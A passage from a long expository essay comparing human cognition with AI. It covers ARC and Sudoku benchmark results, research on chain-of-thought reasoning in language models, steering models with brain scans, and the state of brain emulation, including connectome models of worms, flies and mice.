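| Public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| Public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Very hard Sudoku puzzles | 55.0% | 74.7% (87.4% with a variant suited to small grids) |

In her ablations on the Sudoku puzzles, going back to separate networks for the notes and the answer lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%, and using four layers lowered it to 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks memorised too much of the small training set. Removing the training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as biologically plausible helped the most, since accuracy fell to 56.5% when she restored it.

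The results of these ablations may not apply to ARC. Neither Sudoku score includes a comparison with people. Conventional programs can already solve such puzzles, and Wang and colleagues used one such program to measure how hard each puzzle was.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a version of the model that scored 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored 40% by solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote, but 29.25% with a single attempt. Repetition added little when the model was answering. It scored 38.25% after the first step and about 40.5% after more steps. As ARC Prize found with the earlier model, repetition seems to help mainly during training.

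They also replaced the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank or a random one, and accuracy fell to zero. This failure is less serious than it seems, because neither small model receives the example pairs when it answers. Each receives only the test grid and the label, and has learned during training which rule goes with which label. Removing the label is like giving a person the test grid with no examples.

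These small models learn a rule very differently from people. A person looks at two or three pairs and tries out a possible rule, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau's model trained for about three days on four powerful chips, using hundreds of altered copies of every pair. It would need more training to attempt a new puzzle. Both models also scored below the 64% average of the people LeGris tested.

### General-purpose models take the lead

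Very large models have since overtaken both. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle, a result verified by ARC Prize. That matches the better of the two people who took the hidden test and is far above the average in LeGris's study. Gemini also cost about a third as much per puzzle as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but the costs aren't directly comparable because the small model's figure includes all of its training and Gemini's includes none.

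The 2025 contest strictly limited computing power, and its best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In February 2026 Google announced a verified score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which cost about $14 a puzzle. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve all the puzzles, but any one person would not necessarily score 100%. When ARC Prize introduced the set, it reported that the people it tested averaged about 60%.

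The Decoder described both sets as effectively saturated in March 2026, when ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can complete all the games, and a score of 100% means completing them about as efficiently as people do. At first, every leading model scored below 1%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember.

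ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models. The 37-point gap also reflects the effect of memory, since the model played nearly as efficiently as people only when it kept a fuller record of what it had already worked out. Even the higher score only roughly matches human performance, which is set at 100%.

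None of these results required engineers to build in the core knowledge that Marcus and Davis recommended. The large models learned from enormous amounts of text and images and from training in step-by-step reasoning, which fits the bitter lesson. They may still have some kind of core knowledge, because a model that can't tell an object from its background would struggle with these puzzles. If they do, they learned it, which weakens the argument for building it in, at least for engineers who can train models on this scale. It doesn't weaken the case for Chollet's use of the research, because findings about infants can help people design a good test even if they don't help anyone build a machine that passes it.

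### Do people still learn from less?

A large model and a person both get two or three examples of a new ARC puzzle, but they differ in what they learned beforehand. Griffiths compared the text that GPT-3 learned from to more than 5,000 years of speech. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years. By that count, people learn from far less, but the comparison leaves out everything a person sees and touches, and whatever evolution supplied before birth.

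*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* argues that truly one-shot learning should begin with no outside data or built-in expertise, a standard no adult could meet. CompressARC comes close. It trains from scratch on a single puzzle by looking for a compact description of it. ARC Prize reports a score of 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. This is well below the average person's score, but it shows that a machine can learn something from a handful of grids without any earlier experience.

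The choice of task also affects how efficient a learner looks. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes mice that needed about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67% accuracy in a standard two-choice laboratory task. Mice that were free to explore a maze with 63 junctions learned an efficient route after about ten rewards, roughly 1,000 times faster. Comparing a machine with mice on the first task alone would make mice look like slow learners.

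Omniglot and ARC may make people seem better at learning from a few examples than they generally are, because both use material suited to humans. People drew Omniglot's characters for other people to read, and Chollet chose ARC puzzles that suit what infants know. Someone who learns these tasks quickly might be slow to learn, say, patterns in radio signals, where childhood experience and evolution provide little help.

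People learn from less total experience than machines do, which still matters where examples are expensive or dangerous to collect. BPL shows how findings about people can help there, since its assumptions about pen strokes made up for 25 missing alphabets. But when engineers could get more characters, even by rotating the ones they had, they mostly did that instead of using such findings.

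## Step-by-step reasoning in language models

The large models that now match people on ARC-AGI-1 usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it often reads like what people say when psychologists ask them to think aloud.

Language models' ability to produce useful reasoning may come from several sources. Models learn from text in which people explain their reasoning. Researchers have written prompts based on theories of deliberate thought. Engineers reward models for correct answers, which strengthens whatever patterns of reasoning produce those answers. Only the prompts apply findings about cognition directly, so it matters how much each source contributes.

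### Why extra written steps help

A language model produces text one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. If it has to give the answer to 47 × 36 immediately, it must do all the working in the computation for a few tokens. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it can read those results in its own output and only has to add them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares this to a person doing sums in a notebook to spare short-term memory.

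William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, an idealised transformer that answers immediately can't solve some problems ordinary computers solve efficiently. They also showed that it can solve all of them with enough written steps.

Ben Prystawski and colleagues proposed that step-by-step reasoning also helps because text tends to mention closely related facts together. A model may have read which region a village is in, and elsewhere what the region's climate is like, but nothing about the village's climate. By writing down the region first, the model can connect two facts that never appeared side by side.

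A model can also make a mistake at any step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. Long chains therefore work much better if the model can detect and correct its errors.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google made step-by-step reasoning popular in 2022. They put eight worked examples before each question, and the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, on primary-school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. When they had a model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, the benefit disappeared, so the content of the steps mattered. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question could help even without examples.

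Wei and colleagues justified step-by-step reasoning by asking readers to consider how they would solve a multi-step problem themselves. Their argument relies on introspection rather than an experimental finding, and a teacher who tells pupils to show their working could have suggested the same idea.

### Prompts based on theories of thought

Other researchers did start from psychology, where dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Written reasoning helped models avoid that answer. But the ChatGPT models solved most of the puzzles even without written reasoning, when the researchers made them give the shortest possible answer.

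In 2023, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, including Griffiths, published Tree of Thoughts, which drew on Newell and Simon's description of problem solving as a search through possible steps. The model proposes several next steps, rates how promising each one is, and continues from the best. In the Game of 24, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% with an ordinary chain of thought to 74%. GPT-4o later did even better in Suzgun's experiment by reusing a program.

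*Thinker* (2025) built the distinction between fast and slow thinking into training. The model gives a quick answer, checks it, reasons at length if the check fails, and then summarises the reasoning. Removing the summary stage from a small model's training lowered the accuracy of its quick answers on mathematics tests from 26.75% to 24.84%, though the slow stage often made up for the loss. The summaries therefore seem to improve the model's quick answers, but only slightly.

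### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a large language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without using either theories or human examples of reasoning. It used reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program could check. The company instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but didn't tell it how to reason, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format.

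For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training method compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes all of the right answer's text more likely, including any checking or change of plan, and the wrong answers' text less likely.

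The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it increasingly stopped to reconsider earlier steps. In a later version of the paper, DeepSeek reported a score well above the average human contestant's.

The model had still learned a great deal from people before this training began. DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on trillions of tokens of text, including mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of their reasoning too. Zichen Liu and colleagues found that several base models, including DeepSeek's, sometimes reconsidered their answers before any reinforcement learning.

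Yang Yue and colleagues gave similar models many attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. This suggests that in those models, training mostly made good reasoning more reliable and added little new reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the public version, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.

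### Four habits and an arithmetic game

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, its success should depend on how the model behaves before that training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

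Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, received the same training. Both started out poor at the game, but after training Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked in the models' text for four habits of skilled human problem solvers: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama. The researchers then briefly trained Llama on worked examples that displayed the habits, before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

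Their controls are particularly good. One set of examples showed the habits but always ended in a wrong solution, and Llama improved just as much as it did with correct examples. This makes sense because Llama could learn from the rewards which solutions were right, as long as it had useful ways of looking for them. When the examples had no reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30–35%.

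The experiment doesn't show that all four habits are necessary. Every set of examples that displayed any of the habits included backtracking (abandoning a failed approach), so it isn't clear what the others would have done without it. When Llama learned all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Qwen eventually stopped writing comments such as "too high" and tried one combination after another.

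The researchers also looked for the habits in 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical text. Backtracking and checking were uncommon, probably because people usually publish solutions without the failed attempts. Gandhi and colleagues made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one with many examples of the habits and one with very few. After reinforcement learning, a Llama first trained on the set with many examples matched Qwen, while one first trained on the other set improved little. Another model had rewritten the documents, so the wording wasn't quite what people had written, but the comparison supports the idea that models can acquire these habits from text.

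This is one of the clearer cases of a finding about cognition helping to improve a machine. Gandhi and colleagues cite Newell and Simon's work on human problem solving, and the controls show that the borrowed habits caused the improvement. But another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the examples, so the researchers didn't need transcripts of people. Backtracking was also a standard technique in computer search long before language models. And they tested only small models, mostly on one game, with no human players for comparison.

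### A longer list of mental habits

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science, ranging from logical coherence to awareness of one's own limits. They used a separate model, GPT-4.1, to search for these elements in about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

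The people and 15 of the models worked on the same 30 problems, which needed no special knowledge. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages but is warm in person, and the task was to say what was going on and what to do about it.

Every element in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' reasoning, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there when adjusted for length. People more often considered their circumstances and their own abilities. Some of the other differences may arise because people don't say everything they think, especially when a step is familiar.

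The averages in the paper imply that roughly 40% of the people's attempts and 80% of the models' ended in an answer graded as correct. This gap may overstate the models' advantage, because the people were online volunteers who had to talk throughout. The grading may also have favored answers that resembled a language model's, since GPT-4.1 graded the answers and, for questions without one right answer, compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

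People's reasoning was usually less coherent when they got an answer wrong, but models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent. The models' incorrect attempts contained much less checking than their correct ones, so missing checks may reveal errors better than how sensible the text sounds.

Models also tended to start building a solution immediately, but successful attempts more often began by picking out the relevant details. Li and colleagues therefore turned the typical order of successful reasoning into instructions. For example, the instructions for a dilemma were to identify the conflicting values, list ways to resolve the conflict, and consider the consequences of each.

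| Models, grouped by accuracy without guidance | Average change across all problems | Change on ill-structured problems |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 |

"Ill-structured" problems here are dilemmas, design tasks and case studies, which have no set procedure. The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, improving by 18.8 points. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to follow a plan while solving the problem.

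The vocabulary for this experiment came from psychology, but the plans came from the models' successful attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also the reference answers for questions that couldn't be checked, so some of the gain on dilemmas may come from answers that look more like Claude's. A useful control would replace the instructions with general advice of the same length, written by the same model.

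### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

If written reasoning resembles human deliberation, it might also fail on the same tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse.

| Task | Effect of written reasoning on models |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar, after 15 examples | Most got worse; GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
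| Finding a face again among similar ones | All six scored lower; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | All three learned more slowly; GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | Mixed; on one dataset GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
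| Judging at what level water in two tilted glasses would reach both rims together | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features | Mostly better or little changed; one model often failed to answer |

The vehicle task shows how written reasoning can lower accuracy. One feature predicted the right label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique number plate. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o matched each plate to its label. With reasoning, it kept returning to the general rule and continued to label only about eight of the ten correctly. People asked to explain their answers make a similar mistake. The models' accuracy recovered when the researchers explicitly told them to match the plates.

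So models got worse on only half the tasks where people do. Liu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to differences between people and models. The people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, but models were trained on a lot of text about it. People seem to solve the water problem by imagining the movement, which models may be unable to do whether or not they reason in words. People had to remember dozens of facts about apartments, while the models could look back at them.

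These explanations are reasonable, but the prediction about apartments may also have failed because the original finding about people was wrong. In a large replication and review in 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable evidence that people choose better when distracted than when they deliberate. The finding about faces is better supported, since many laboratories reproduced it in 2014.

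Liu and colleagues also checked whether randomly chosen tasks would have shown as much harm from written reasoning. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without it, and none had as large an average drop in performance as their own 50 results. Those 50 results came from only six tasks, though, so they are less independent than the test assumes. Psychology still seems to have been a good guide to where written reasoning might fail.

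The newest model the researchers tested, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, scored 57.7% on part of the grammar task, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. They couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so this compares two different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drop on that task, which suggests that the harm from step-by-step reasoning isn't inevitable.

More recent studies use other tasks, so they don't show whether current models would repeat these results. They do find that reasoning can still hurt performance. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that reasoning helps with common-sense questions about what someone means, but can turn a correct first answer into a wrong one on some trick questions. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, finds that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026)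 cites evidence that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

Long reasoning may also be a sign that a problem is hard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted how accurately people answered the same everyday questions. If models write more about hard questions, long answers will be wrong more often even when the extra writing does no harm. Experiments that limit the length are better evidence of whether long reasoning causes errors. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a limit reduced failures on questions about what other people believe or want.

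### Reasoning that isn't in the text

A model's written steps may not be the steps that produced its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the standard school method. During training it had learned a way to add that nobody designed and, separately, how people explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave explanations that didn't match how they had made their choices.

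People also seem able to reason without language. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) summarises two kinds of evidence for this. Brain scans suggest that language and difficult problem solving mainly involve different brain networks, and studies of patients with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, suggest that logical reasoning doesn't depend on it. A theory of human reasoning based only on what people say could therefore miss much of the process.

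People and models can both benefit from working through a problem step by step. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models word analogies that contained misleading similarities of meaning. These similarities made both perform worse, and led people to work through the problem in sequence. The researchers regard it as an open question whether steps help people and models for the same reasons.

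### Steering models with brain scans

If much reasoning isn't in the words, brain recordings might supply something that text doesn't. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), of Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, tried using them in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*.

Researchers used brain scans of people solving deductive problems. Finance.ua reports that the scans came from an open dataset, and that the team gave the same problems to ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' internal activity predicted a substantial part of the predictable activity in brain regions involved in reasoning, but much less when only one type of reasoning was considered at a time. This suggests that much of the match comes from broad differences between types of problem, and less from the details of how people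 solve them.

The team then used the scans to change how the models worked. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers. Steering, in its simplest form, adds another list to it:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Xiao and colleagues derived the directions from patterns that the models' activity shared with the brain scans. They applied these directions while a model was answering, and also used brain data in further training. According to Finance.ua, accuracy improved in all ten models, by up to 13 percentage points in some experiments, and the method also worked on somewhat different kinds of problems.

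This is a direct attempt to put information from human brains into a machine. Thirteen points is a substantial gain, but it is the largest reported, not the typical one, and an improvement over the unsteered model doesn't show that the brain data caused it. The directions also depend on the model's own activity, which may be enough to produce the gain. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models on deductive and other reasoning with directions taken entirely from the models. A comparison with directions derived in the same way from scrambled scans would help identify the cause. If those worked as well, the brain data would have contributed nothing to the gain.

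A resemblance between models and brain scans is also easier to find than one might expect. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports high correlations with brain scans for several kinds of network, including ones not specially trained on human data.

Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, used electrical recordings from the scalp to adjust which words a small Llama model attended to. Its reading comprehension improved by 0.4–1.4%. The task was different, but this smaller gain suggests that 13-point gains from brain recordings may not be typical.

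### Mathematics

Written reasoning has taken models further past people in mathematics than in any other field. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which about 11% of the contestants won. Neither model solved the final problem, but some contestants did, so the models outperformed most contestants but not the best.

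DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 past Olympiad geometry problems, while an average gold medallist would have solved about 41. It combines a language model that suggests new points and lines with a program that works out what follows from them. The model learned from large numbers of computer-generated proofs, not from records of people solving problems.

By 2026 the comparison had moved from students to professional mathematicians. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's proof of "blowup" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as an example of a complex skill that models have mastered. Mathematicians have tried for decades to find out whether a smooth flow can break down in this way. If the proof stands up to checking, a model has succeeded where specialists had not, though they did not have the same computing power.

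Findings about cognition explain rather little of the improvement in language models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without anyone giving it a theory of how people reason. Its builders relied on an automatic way of checking answers and on human mathematics, as Deep Blue's builders relied on human chess knowledge. Models can also practise on far more problems than a student could and make many attempts at each.

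Habits such as checking and backtracking probably matter, and Gandhi and colleagues show that a model without them can fail to improve. But once a model has picked up these habits from text, reinforcement learning strengthens them without help from psychologists. Further guidance based on the study of reasoning seems to add less where answers are easy to check. In Li and colleagues' experiment, such guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy on algorithmic problems, the ones closest to calculation, by 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.6.

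## Copying a brain without understanding it

Brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a mind if nobody can work out how people think. Researchers would record how the parts of one brain are arranged and how each part behaves, then simulate the whole brain on a computer. This would be roughly like photocopying a letter in Finnish without being able to read Finnish.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument that this would produce human-level AI. It has three premises:

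1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, by which he means within centuries.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.

He concludes that such AI will exist before long, unless something like a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and kidneys fit this definition, and he thinks the brain probably does too. The brain might not fit if a non-physical mind influences its neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

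To support the second premise, he claims that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of a machine's physics emulates the machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological systems. This is a good argument that brains can be emulated in principle, but it is little help in judging whether emulation will take 30 years or 300.

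The third premise is true almost by definition. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of internal processes detailed enough to reproduce a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. For this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether the copy would understand anything. His definition also makes the argument rely more on the second premise, because a model that doesn't behave like the original isn't yet an emulation.

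### From slices to a running model

Emulating a brain takes four steps:

1. Map the connections. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
2. Assign properties to the cells, such as how easily each neuron fires and whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.
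3. Simulate all the cells together.
4. Check the simulation against the animal's behaviour and, ideally, against recordings of its neurons.

The second step is harder than it may seem. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, notes that an engineer who traces a radio's parts and draws the circuit diagram knows enough to reproduce what it does. But the engineer already knows how a resistor behaves, whereas a picture of a neuron doesn't show how it will respond to a signal.

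*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says an emulation has to produce a system's outputs through the same internal activity, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's minimum standard for emulation includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their connections, and differences between cell types.

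### The worm and the fly

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their wiring in 1986, but researchers still struggle to reproduce the worm's behaviour. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint that uses the worm's wiring, called earlier attempts to model its brain and behaviour "largely unsatisfying".

The map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or in which direction. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring predicted these responses poorly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't connected to. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm wriggled towards simulated food in realistic zigzags, but its builders used recordings of neural activity as well as the wiring.

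Models of the fruit fly have been more successful, even though its brain is much larger. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used this wiring to build a working model of about 127,000 neurons.

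They treated every neuron as the same simple device, whose voltage follows this rule:

change in v per millisecond = (g − (v − rest)) / 20

Here v is the neuron's voltage, and "rest" is −52 millivolts. Incoming signals raise or lower g, which then fades over a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each synapse, or point of contact between two neurons, changes g by 0.275 millivolts. With these settings, a single signal has to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275. The other numbers came from earlier studies, the wiring diagram, and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

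When researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the model's success depended on the real wiring.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the mouthparts extend, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 95% of the types, though predicting "no movement" every time would have been right about 87%. Across all 164 predictions they could test, 91% were consistent with the experiments, or 84% without the 95 easy predictions of no movement.

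Researchers had thought a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would inhibit feeding, and experiments on flies confirmed it.

Some failures followed from the model's assumptions. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. The model also leaves out hunger, learning and the slower chemical signals that caused problems in modeling the worm. Shiu and colleagues were testing how particular signals travel through the brain, which falls far short of showing that the model would behave like a living fly.

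In their 2024 model of the fly's visual system, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues kept the measured wiring and estimated the missing properties differently, by training the model to detect motion. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the model's predictions matched recordings from real neurons in dozens of experiments. This suggests that knowing what a circuit is for can make up for some missing measurements, but the approach requires some of the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

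### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The map includes over 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They compared this activity with the wiring and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected.

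The consortium also trained an artificial network on the recordings to predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. This "digital twin" learned to match the neurons' activity but didn't simulate the mapped wiring, so it isn't an emulation in the sense used here. The mapped tissue is about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and many of its connections lead outside the block, so even a perfect simulation would lack much of the tissue's normal input.

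### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A company video showed a virtual fly walking to pieces of banana, cleaning its antennae and eating, next to a display of its brain activity. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon also wants to fully emulate a mouse brain within two years.

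Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly. Taste or dust in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the model. Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the body, and every 15 milliseconds the software reads the activity of a few of them and turns it into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and describes the visual activity in the display as somewhat "decorative".

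The brain model therefore did much less than the video implied. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 neurons that coordinate movement in a real fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. A short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" could have produced much the same video.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says a random network connected to the same body might also walk. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and said it was fair to call the result less than a full copy of a fly. The obvious test is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the virtual fly behaves the same way. Shiu's group had shuffled the wiring in the original brain model, but Eon's account of the embodied fly doesn't include such a test.

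Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes the first wiring diagram to cover both an adult fly's brain and its nerve cord. It suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's movement, so the nerve cord is an important omission from Eon's model.

### What a human brain would cost

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and could cost around $1 by 2030. It gives budgets of $1 billion for a complete map of a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the human budget allows a little over $1 per neuron and depends on the projected fall in cost.

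Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an earlier estimate, from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The total is roughly $100–300 per neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion. Corrections make up more than 95% of the total, so lowering the cost depends mainly on whether software can take over that work.

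A wiring diagram is also only the first step toward emulating a brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies a lack of experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of computers and algorithms, and reports that nobody has recorded the activity of an entire brain at single-neuron resolution. It describes faithful emulation as increasingly plausible for animals with under a million neurons, perhaps within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

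*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reports that researchers can map ever larger brains but are falling behind in recording their activity. It calls for better ways to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. It isn't yet clear how much anyone can infer this way. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first convincing demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain.

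The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. This estimate is a guess about data nobody has collected, and earlier guesses were too optimistic. In 2009, for example, Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project's attempt to simulate brain tissue in detail, said a simulated human brain could be ready within ten years.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

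Emulation might be unnecessary if a complete map and unlimited recordings were enough to explain a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a chip whose design is fully known.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The pair simulated the chip starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

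Engineers understand such a chip as a set of modules that together fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, perform an operation such as addition, and store the result in small memories called registers. A successful method should reveal some of this organisation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
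| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | There is no "*Donkey Kong* transistor"; each does a small part of a general operation such as addition |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | Some responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined had no direct role in setting the brightness |
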